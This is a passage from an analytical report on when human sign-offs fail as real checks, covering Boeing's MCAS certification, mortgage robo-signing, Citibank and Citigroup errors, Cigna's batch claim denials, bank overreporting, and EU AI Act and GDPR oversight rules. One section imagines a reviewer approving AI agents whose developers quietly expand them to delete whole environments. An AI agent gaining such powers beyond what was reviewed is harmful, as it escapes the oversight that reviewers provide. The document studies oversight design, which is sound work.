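The FAA originally kept both safety analyses for itself, but later handed them to Boeing as it delegated more of the certification work. It had delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing was therefore approving more of its own work as the deadline approached, including documents on a system whose redesign the FAA's oversight office didn't know about.

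Several people approved changes without information they needed. A few hours after managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed, unaware that the redesign had made the software more powerful. The committee couldn't establish whether the technical pilot knew this himself. Prosecutors later charged him with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

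Michael Teal, Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX, approved MCAS. He told the committee he had not known that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a pilot who took 10 seconds to respond might lose the aircraft. Although he approved it for Boeing and was not making a finding on the FAA's behalf, the case shows that a senior person's signature is weak evidence that they understood the system.

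Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It says its employees repeatedly told regulators about the software, sometimes describing it as new, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version during flight tests. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that Boeing disclosed the system's existence, but objects that information about how MCAS worked reached separate FAA offices in fragments.

After the first crash, the FAA drafted a review that found gaps in Boeing's information but no "noncompliances". *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, similarly found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. So the paperwork could protect the people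 who signed it even if it didn't show that the aircraft was safe.

### How much did dependence on Boeing matter?

The 2013 meeting is the clearest case of a reviewer putting the company first. Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". They also noted that every new "buzzword" cost Boeing and its customers money because manuals and training had to change. The reviewer had a duty to represent the FAA, but he approved a description that his colleagues had chosen partly to avoid more FAA scrutiny. MCAS was part of the speed trim system, so the description was technically correct and would have been easy to accept.

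Boeing's simulator result is harder to interpret. Between 2015 and 2018 Boeing recorded the 10-second reaction in six versions of an internal document, which at least four reviewers had prepared, approved or received. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to. The reviewers had to decide for themselves whether to report it, and as Boeing employees they had obvious reasons not to. But they might also have believed that their job was only to check whether the design met the written requirements.

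In other cases, missing or wrong information is enough to explain what happened. When one engineer asked in June 2016 what MCAS would do with faulty sensor data, a colleague wrongly replied that it would shut down immediately. Anyone who believed this would have had little reason to object, regardless of who employed them.

Boeing's engineers also wrongly assumed that a pilot would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation as a familiar stabiliser fault and respond within about four seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react when a failed sensor set off other alarms as well. The engineers knew aircraft well, but this question required expertise in how people respond to confusing warnings. The FAA's oversight office was also short of expertise, since some of its technical staff were new and had limited experience of certification.

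Schedule pressure also affected people who weren't reviewers. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and MCAS threatened that goal. Teal received company shares after the MAX's first flight, partly for keeping the programme on schedule. An independent reviewer might still have felt deadline pressure but would have had less to lose by missing the deadline.

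Being independent of Boeing didn't guarantee better oversight. The FAA's test pilots, whom Boeing wasn't paying, knew about the redesign but didn't tell the agency's other offices. The FAA's draft review concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from Boeing's safety assessment. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee said that even after the crashes, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

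Reviewers' dependence on Boeing probably made it less likely that a concern would be reported outside the company. It doesn't explain why the concerns arose or why colleagues answered them badly. More than two years before the first crash, an engineer who was one of Boeing's own reviewers asked about both the single sensor and the repeated activations, which were central problems in both crashes. His questions are the best evidence against the idea that the reviewers were simply captured.

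The investigation can't show how often reviewers' dependence on the company changed their findings, because the committee started from an aircraft that had crashed. To measure this, researchers would have to compare company reviewers with independent ones on the same designs, including designs that turned out to be safe.

### What reviewers said about pressure

Boeing surveyed its reviewers in November 2016, while they were still certifying the MAX. More than 520 took part. The House committee, which obtained the results from a whistleblower, gives these figures:

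- 39 per cent reported undue pressure, or roughly 200 people.
- Of those, 80 per cent had encountered it more than once.
- 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

The committee says in one place that the 39 per cent had "experienced" undue pressure, and in another that they had "perceived potential" pressure. The second description could include someone who felt uneasy about a manager's request but wasn't sure it was improper. Reviewers with complaints may also have been more likely to respond. The figure shows that many reviewers felt pressure, but it doesn't show that 39 per cent of their findings were wrong.

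In their survey comments, reviewers named heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about their dual role as sources of pressure. More staff and time would ease the first two even if Boeing continued to pay the reviewers, but the dual role comes from working for the company while acting for its regulator. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasized that 97 per cent of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure, but reviewers who know the procedure can still be afraid to use it.

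The FAA's safety staff also complained of pressure. A contractor surveyed all 7,147 of them between October 2019 and February 2020, and 1,814 replied. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 per cent of respondents agreed that outside pressure, such as from industry, gets in the way of safety decisions. They worked for the government, not Boeing, so the pressure must have reached them by some route other than their salaries. Some described companies appealing to more senior officials until one gave the answer the company wanted.

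Across all the FAA's safety staff, 69 per cent of respondents were comfortable reporting safety concerns, but 49 per cent said they didn't report them because nobody would act. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so some people must have given both answers. Protection from retaliation would do little for staff who stay silent only because they expect their managers to ignore them.

### New rules, old employer

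Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Under the law, the FAA must approve each new reviewer a manufacturer selects, and the manufacturer may not stop reviewers from contacting the agency. A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a reviewer's work can face a civil penalty. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical system before delegating findings on it. Such a check might have caught the four-second assumption behind MCAS.

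These changes give the FAA more say over who becomes a reviewer and make it easier for reviewers to speak up, but the manufacturer still pays them. In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General doubted whether the FAA's oversight could reliably identify future high-risk problems at Boeing. It made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them.

The law also created a panel of outside experts. It examined every company with delegated authority to design and produce airliners, according to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024). The panel's evidence included seven surveys and more than 250 interviews and meetings with employees at six Boeing sites, according to NTD's *FAA Expert Panel Finds Boeing Safety Culture ‘Inadequate and Confusing’*. Employees who checked Boeing's planes questioned whether they could raise problems without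 fear of retaliation (Koenig, 2024). These interviews confirm that the fear still existed, but they don't give a percentage to compare with the 29 per cent from 2016.

By then Boeing had reorganised its review unit. The panel considered the new structure better but still saw opportunities for retaliation, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking", as quoted in Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024). A furlough is a temporary layoff, and the ranking helps decide who is laid off first. A manager could therefore punish a reviewer without interfering in her findings. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted them all in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

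Boeing kept its delegated authority over designs throughout these reforms, and in 2025 the FAA renewed it for three years. Each finished plane also needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume for some aircraft of both types, with Boeing and FAA staff issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

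This alternation could provide evidence that the crash investigations couldn't, because Boeing's reviewers and the FAA's inspectors would be examining similar planes from the same factories. If inspectors found many more defects in the FAA's weeks, or if planes certified in Boeing's weeks had more trouble in service, dependence on Boeing would be a likely reason. The comparison would only work if Boeing couldn't choose which planes fell into which week. The FAA's inspectors are also an imperfect standard, since the inspector general found weaknesses in how the agency identifies problems in 737 and 787 production, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

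### An internal reviewer at an AI company

Suppose Ingrid Moen, the fictional engineer, becomes an internal reviewer who approves AI agents before her company deploys them. She approves one that can restart a single service. Three months later, its developers let it delete and rebuild whole environments. They record the change as an extension of the approved agent, much as Boeing treated MCAS as an addition to speed trim, and tell her only that they have made some improvements.

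Moen asks what the agent will do if its monitoring data are wrong. A colleague replies that other safeguards would catch the problem, and no rule requires her to take the question further. She can sign or delay the release. If she delays several releases, managers can send the next agent to a different reviewer without dismissing or even criticising her, so she stays in the process by not obstructing it.

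Wanting to be consulted again pushes the reviewer towards approval, though an outsider who saw her name on every release might think she had a lot of influence.

Her position is in some ways weaker than that of Boeing's reviewers. They had the backing of a regulator that could legally refuse a certificate, whereas many companies can change an AI agent's permissions without asking any outside authority. Her approvals could also go out of date sooner, because an AI agent could receive a new model or wider permissions several times a year, while MCAS had one major redesign in the year before certification.

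Boeing's experience suggests some precautions, although nobody has shown how well they would work for AI. Moen's company could require a new review whenever an agent gains a more dangerous permission, whatever the developers call the change. Somebody outside the product team could assign the reviewers and set their pay. Moen could also have the right to take an unanswered question to a person who doesn't share the team's deadline. Replacing her with an outsider would have a drawback, since the engineer who saw the danger of relying on a single sensor worked for Boeing and knew enough about MCAS to ask about it.

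## When does a signature in finance and insurance stop being a check?

Boeing's reviewers generally knew a lot about aircraft but found it hard to press a concern against their employer's wishes. Banks and insurers have often collected signatures from people who had not read the case, or who had read it but could not see the mistake. Some of these signers worked for companies that saved money when they signed quickly. Others had every reason to get the decision right and still approved a disaster, so their cases help to separate the effects of bad incentives from those of confusing screens and impossible workloads.

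### Robo-signing

In many American states, a lender has to go to court before it can take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender often asks the judge to rule without a trial, based on an affidavit, a sworn statement from an employee who claims to know the facts of the loan. In 2010, borrowers' lawyers questioned some of these employees under oath. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*, their testimony showed that a few people were signing large numbers of affidavits, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

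Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team of 14 at GMAC Mortgage, was the best-known signer. According to the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and about 400 new requests arrived each day. He estimated that an affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take more than 33 hours, while an eight-hour day allowed 72 seconds for each. Some of the documents were simpler than affidavits, but his estimate could be right only if those took almost no time.

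Stephan could look up the loan in GMAC's computer system. He compared the principal, interest, late charges and money held for taxes and insurance with the figures in the affidavit, and checked the borrower's name and his own authority to sign. He didn't read the other paragraphs. In the Maine affidavit, he swore that a true copy of the loan note was attached, but he testified that he never checked for attachments. A notary stamped his affidavits later, without him present.

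He relied on outside lawyers to get the contents right, and neither he nor his staff verified them. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* quotes testimony from Beth Ann Cottrell, a Chase employee in a similar job, that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". Each signer could assume that someone else had checked the contents.

Stephan's pay did not depend on how many documents he or his department processed. He had received three days of training and believed he was following GMAC's procedures. Workload therefore explains his behaviour better than private gain does. But GMAC set the workload and had a reason to keep it high. As long as courts accepted the affidavits, the company gained nothing from having him spend longer on each one.

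That changed once borrowers' lawyers started questioning the signers. GMAC's parent company, Ally, halted evictions in 23 states, according to the ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. In 2012 Ally and four other large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

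### Three approvals for one payment

Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020 it meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders. Instead it sent them nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money, and so paid off the loan before it was due.

Federal judge Jesse Furman reconstructed the error in a February 2021 ruling. Citibank's software could make this interest payment only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan and diverted the principal to an internal account. To divert it, they had to enter that account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". A contractor in India filled in only the "principal" field, believing that was enough. The second contractor, who checked the entry, and the Citibank manager in Delaware who gave final approval believed the same.

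The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount. A correct payment would have produced the same warning, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

The second and third approvals added almost no protection against this error because all three reviewers shared the same wrong belief about the software. If each had missed one error in ten, and their mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have missed only one in a thousand. None of them stood to gain from sending away $900 million, and the court did not blame a heavy workload. The best explanation is the screen design, together with poor training in how the fields worked.

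Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could. An appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022, calling its result a "huge windfall" for the lenders, according to Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ Gives Citi Win in 500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022). Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). Citibank's main regulator had fined it $400 million in October 2020 for long-standing weaknesses in risk management, without singling out the Revlon payment.

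### A box with 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gives the sequence of events almost to the second.

| Time | What happened | What the trader could see |
|---|---|---|
| 08:54 | The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index, not the field for dollars | A value of −58 million, because a price feed had failed and the software used −1 as the price |
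| 08:56 | The software listed 711 warnings in one box | The first 18 lines, with a choice to override the soft warnings or cancel everything |
| Before 08:56:40 | It asked for final confirmation | A total of about $196 billion |
| 09:07 | The trader checked a separate risk system | An unexpected and fast-growing short position of $800 million |
| 09:10 | The trader cancelled the order | |

Some of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and these removed $248 billion of the order. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader dismissed together with one click. The first orders reached the trading algorithm less than a minute after the box appeared. At two seconds per line, reading all 711 warnings would have taken nearly 24 minutes.

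The most useful warning was about the basket's total value, but it showed no figure because the market data was missing. Other fields showed the value correctly, but the trader looked only at the one displaying 58 million, the number they expected. The warning box was therefore a poor check, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) also concludes that traders could easily click through it.

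It is harder to blame the screen for the mistake at the final confirmation. The box showed a single total that was more than 3,000 times too large, and the trader clicked "OK". After dismissing hundreds of warnings, the trader may not have read this one closely, but that is a guess.

Other people could also have stopped the sale. The desk that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. Another team's system filtered out all but eight of those alerts, and that team raised the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A European index briefly fell about 4 per cent, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

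The trader had nothing to gain from the mistake, so incentives explain little of this case. Soft blocks also sent the decision back to the trader rather than to a second person. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, and a similar limit in London would have stopped the whole order. It would have worked whether or not anybody was paying attention, so such limits are also attractive for people who approve AI agents' commands.

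The two regulators fined the firm about £61.6 million in total. The PRA considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls in earlier years. Traders may have had no reason to click carelessly, but the firm had been slow to fix a box it knew they could ignore.

### Cigna's batch denials

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but in many states a doctor at the company must review the claim first. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022 through a system called PXDX. An algorithm compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and sent claims that didn't match to a doctor to reject.

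Former Cigna employees said the company's doctors saw no patient records and signed the rejections in batches. One former Cigna doctor described clicking through 50 claims in ten seconds. ProPublica took its average of 1.2 seconds per claim from company documents and did not publish the calculation. The figure is probably the time spent on a batch divided by the number of claims in it, so it shouldn't be read as the time a doctor spent looking at each claim. At that average, 300,000 rejections would take about 100 hours of doctors' time.

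One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Reviewing each for five minutes would have taken her about five years of full-time work. That workload followed from a business decision. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created PXDX, told ProPublica that manual reviews would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors.

In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, having previously paid every claim for it without review. An internal estimate projected that the company would reject more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per rejected claim. Former executives said that processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars. Denying claims for this test was therefore profitable only if doctors did not spend time reviewing them.

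Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anybody care. But patients can still receive the bill. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, had to appeal twice before an outside reviewer found that his $350 vitamin D test had been necessary.

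Company incentives explain this case best. The doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had handled, which may have encouraged speed, but ProPublica did not report that their pay depended on the count. Cigna gained much more directly. The doctor was what Crootof and colleagues call a stand-in, whose name let the company present the output of a matching rule as a medical decision.

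Few people would have discovered any mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. A congressional committee later noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a private form of the government's insurance for older people, appealed about a fifth of denied requests for advance approval. About 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded, according to ProPublica. This doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the PXDX batch denials were mistaken, because advance approval is a different process and patients with strong cases are presumably the most likely to appeal. Some of the batch denials probably did stop payment for useless tests. Cigna could have measured the error rate by having independent doctors fully review a random sample of the rejected claims.

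Cigna members have since filed a class action over PXDX in California, as The Hospitalist reported. They accuse the company of failing to give claims the thorough and fair review that state insurance rules require.

### Why banks report too much

Checks can also fail because reviewers raise too many objections. American banks must file a suspicious-activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when they suspect a customer of laundering money. FinCEN makes the reports available to investigators. A bank risks a large fine for missing a launderer but none for reporting an honest customer.

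Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modeled the effects of this one-sided penalty. A bank pays to examine a transaction, receives an imperfect signal of whether it is criminal, and decides whether to report it. Investigators see only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the transaction looked to the bank. If they later uncover laundering that the bank did not report, they fine the bank.

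Let q be the chance that a transaction is criminal even though it looks clean, d the chance that investigators uncover it without a report, c the cost of filing a report, and F the fine. The bank reports even clean-looking transactions when:

F > c/(qd)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of transactions are criminal and the bank's examination correctly classifies 90 per cent of criminal transactions and 90 per cent of legitimate ones. A transaction that looks suspicious then has about an 8.3 per cent chance of being criminal, and one that looks clean has about a 0.11 per cent chance. If a report costs $100 and investigators uncover a tenth of unreported laundering, the bank will report every transaction once the fine for missing it exceeds about $892,000.

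When the bank reports only suspicious transactions, about one report in 12 concerns a real crime. When it reports everything, the rate drops to one in 100, the same as for transactions chosen at random, so investigators learn nothing from the fact that a transaction was reported. This is another form of defensive refusal, because the bank protects itself by passing on decisions it could have made better alone.

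Takáts recommends moderate fines rather than none, and possibly a fee for each report. If examining a transaction costs $10 in the same example, a fine below about $23,000 would leave the bank with no reason to examine it. The fee would make the bank hesitate before sending a useless report. A fee of $100 would double the cost of reporting, and so double the fine the bank could face before it started reporting everything. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, so that they changed behaviour without making banks poorer on average.

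In the model, the government investigates more when laundering becomes more harmful, so banks are more likely to be fined for anything they miss. The fine should therefore fall to keep them from overreporting. The United States instead raised fines after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

American data fit the theory reasonably well. FinCEN's fines for neglecting reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN complained that institutions seemed to be filing reports to avoid trouble, whether or not they found the conduct suspicious.

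These trends do not prove that excess reports caused the fall in prosecutions. The fall began before the stricter laws of 2001, and prosecutors may have changed their priorities for other reasons. Takáts also assumes that a report is only a yes or no. Real reports describe the transaction, so a capable investigator can sort strong reports from weak ones, although this takes time.

Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that after European banks gained more freedom to judge risks themselves, banks in most countries filed more reports, but of lower quality, because they feared sanctions for not reporting. The Netherlands was an exception, so fear of sanctions does not always have this effect.

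Two studies of Italy disagree. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) concluded from data for 2009 to 2012 that Italian bankers were probably reporting too many innocent transactions. Part of that conclusion was inferred from a theoretical model, because nobody can directly count the criminal transactions that banks missed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to poor reports. This is more direct evidence about how banks respond to oversight, but an inspection can also teach a bank what to look for, which a fine for one missed report may not.

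In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting US institutions concentrate their anti-money-laundering work on higher-risk activity. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), regulators would be expected to pursue significant or systemic failures and focus less on minor technical ones. Comments closed on 9 June, and BDO lists a final rule as the next step, with roughly a year for institutions to comply.

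If banks no longer expected a severe penalty for one honest mistake, they would have less reason to report every doubtful customer. This resembles Takáts's proposal for lower fines. But the proposed reform mainly concerns how banks run their anti-laundering programmes, and K2 Integrity lists changes to suspicious-activity reports among the reforms still to come. A compliance officer deciding on a single transaction may still find it safest to report.

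### Lenders with a slider, and loan officers paid by volume

Despite these failures, people can still improve on a machine's decision. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) ran a field experiment on a lending platform where an algorithm recommended how much credit to give each borrower. They randomly gave some lenders a slider that let them adjust the model's output. These lenders moved further from the machine's recommendations than lenders without the slider, and their loans performed better.

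Random assignment makes this unusually good evidence that discretion itself helped. A lender may know that a customer has just lost an important contract, or that a billing dispute caused a late payment, before this appears in the algorithm's data. The slider let lenders use such knowledge without discarding the algorithm's assessment. It also left the adjustment visible, so a firm could later compare the lender's decision with the algorithm's.

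Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied nearly the reverse arrangement in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020). At a large European bank, loan officers entered facts about an applicant into a rating model, and the bank granted the loan only if the rating passed a cut-off. The officers could not override the result, but part of their pay depended on the volume of loans they made.

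But the officers could change the inputs and run the model again. Across almost a quarter of a million applications, they did so more often when the first rating fell just short of the cut-off. When the bank moved the cut-off, the extra attempts moved with it. Loans that had needed more attempts defaulted more often than their final ratings implied, so many of the changes must have made the applicants look safer than they were, though others may have corrected honest mistakes, such as a forgotten source of income.

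The bank had tried to remove human judgement from the decision, but the officers brought it back through the model's inputs, where nobody was looking for it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they lacked formal authority but kept some real authority, because they controlled those inputs. Their blame ratio was also close to zero, since they gained when a loan went through and, unlike the bank, lost little when the borrower stopped paying.

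Lenders on the experimental platform had a better reason to use their knowledge honestly, because their own firms lost money on bad credit and they had no approval quota to meet by moving the slider. This difference in pay and accountability could explain why human input helped in one setting and hurt in the other. But the two studies also differed in their borrowers, their software and how people could influence decisions. Neither study varied how the lenders were paid. To isolate the effect of pay, a bank could give all its loan officers the same slider, reward some for the number of loans and others for repayment, and compare the defaults.

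## Do legal rules reward a human's presence or the quality of the review?

Many states require that a doctor make any decision to reject care as unnecessary, so Cigna had a legal reason to put doctors' names on its rejections. A rule like this gives a company a reason to employ a reviewer. What the company must prove determines whether it also has a reason to employ a careful one. Some rules require only that a person be present. Others depend on whether the reviewer had the skill and power to intervene, whether she examined the case, or what happened to the people affected.

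Arizona's exemption for test cars applied when a person was on board, whether or not that person watched the road. The rules below require more than presence, at least as written.

| Rule | What it mainly rewards | Does a nominal reviewer help the company? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, test of whether a system is high-risk | Nothing about the reviewer, since the system's purpose decides | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence and authority | Not legally, but inspectors may struggle to tell |
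| EU data protection law, Article 22 | A real human decision | Not if she simply follows the machine |
| US exemption for some clinical software | A professional's opportunity to review | Yes, if the software lets her check its reasoning |
| California's rule on insurance denials | Actual review of the patient's case | No, because an unread denial breaks the rule |
| California's bar on blaming autonomous AI | Results, since a lawsuit starts from a harm | Little, though an outside reviewer may share the blame |

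### Competence and authority in the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

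- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

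A qualified overseer with full authority might satisfy these articles even if she seldom used that authority, though a receptionist with orders to approve everything would not. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires the deployer to show that its overseer has ever changed a result. Neither mentions her pay, her targets or her dependence on the deployer. Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, the articles address power and knowledge. They touch on self-control by warning about over-reliance, but leave out the overseer's intentions.

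Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. Separate checks are useful because extra reviewers add little when they all share a mistaken belief, as Citibank's three approvers did. But two people who learned the job from the same manual could still make the same mistake.

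Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that outsiders cannot see whether an overseer is able to correct a machine. A regulator can see that the deployer appointed and trained somebody, but this is "a poor proxy" for the ability itself. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for a torn ligament, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Clinicians like these would probably count as competent under Article 26. Bauer runs a compliance firm, which may profit if companies find compliance hard to prove, but the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly finds that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough evidence of oversight.

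Companies can also choose overseers who gain from being consulted. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes companies that dismissed senior staff and now hire them as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise the software that replaced them. It gives no count of such cases. These contractors would bring the expertise that Article 26 requires, but they would lose their income if the software no longer needed supervision.

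The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave deployers more time by postponing the high-risk rules a few days before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system put on the market before the rules apply generally doesn't have to meet them until its design changes significantly, so providers have a reason to launch early.

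The same regulation weakened a separate duty to train staff. Companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amended text of Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, still requires competent overseers.

### Adding a person does not make a system low-risk

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid them just by putting a person at the end of the process, because classification depends on what the system is for. A tool that ranks job applicants for a recruiter is high-risk even if the recruiter makes every final choice. Even an attentive reviewer with the power to overturn the output does not by herself change the classification.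 This is stricter than Bauer's reading, in which the draft denies an exemption only where the person can't overturn the output.

The Act does exempt some systems that play only a minor part in a decision. The provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions and does not profile people:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
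- It compares completed human decisions with earlier patterns, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review.
- It prepares material for an assessment that has yet to begin.

When an official decides claims for public benefits, software that finds the relevant laws and internal guidance for her could be exempt as preparation. If the software recommended refusing a particular claim, it could not use that exemption, because the Commission considers a specific recommendation to play a decisive role. This fits the evidence that people give a machine's advice extra weight once departing from it becomes risky. The Commission would also assess linked components together, so a provider could not split an AI agent into harmless-looking steps and exempt each one.

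A provider could still benefit from a reviewer in name only under the second and third conditions, because they depend on a person having finished her work before the AI begins. A deployer could have officials enter a hasty provisional decision, then describe the AI as merely checking it. The draft makes this harder by requiring the person to have completed every necessary step of the assessment. Any later human review must be "meaningful and comprehensive" and consider the same elements as the original decision. But the provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasoning and register the system. Authorities can ask for the document, but it may describe officials as careful when they are actually very hurried.

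The European Commission published the draft guidelines for comment on 19 May 2026. It acknowledges that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### SCHUFA and the decision the bank didn't really make

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to the law firm TLT, a company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, she has explicitly consented, or the law allows them. When a company relies on a contract or consent, she can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

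The word "solely" in Article 22 makes a reviewer valuable to the company, because the article no longer applies if a person really makes the decision. European data protection authorities wrote in guidelines first issued in 2017 that a company can't avoid the article with a token human, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The CJEU considered a related tactic in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA for details, but it gave only a general explanation and treated the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision about her, because the bank was responsible for granting or refusing the loan.

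SCHUFA's argument would have left OQ with little protection. The bank could say its staff had made the decision, while SCHUFA, which understood the score, could say it had only calculated it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, notes that people affected by an automated decision are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". OQ would have lost that right if Article 22 had not applied.

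The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, this means human involvement at the bank made no difference as long as staff followed the scores. The law firm Bristows writes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it to be protected.

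A clerk who signs every refusal therefore does not take the score outside Article 22. But the court did not specify how often a lender must follow a score before it counts as drawing strongly on it. If clerks approved three in ten low-scoring applicants after looking at their circumstances, the agency would have a better argument that its score falls outside the article. A lender that wanted this argument might encourage its clerks to override the score occasionally, whether or not they had a good reason. A high override rate is better evidence of independence than a signature, but it doesn't show that the overrides were right.

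In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the article would no longer have been a prohibition with limited exceptions, and companies could have treated an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. By March 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise draft in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the change. That draft was still under negotiation and did not settle the law. The July 2026 regulation that postponed the AI Act's rules did not change Article 22.

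### A reviewer who could check, and one who must

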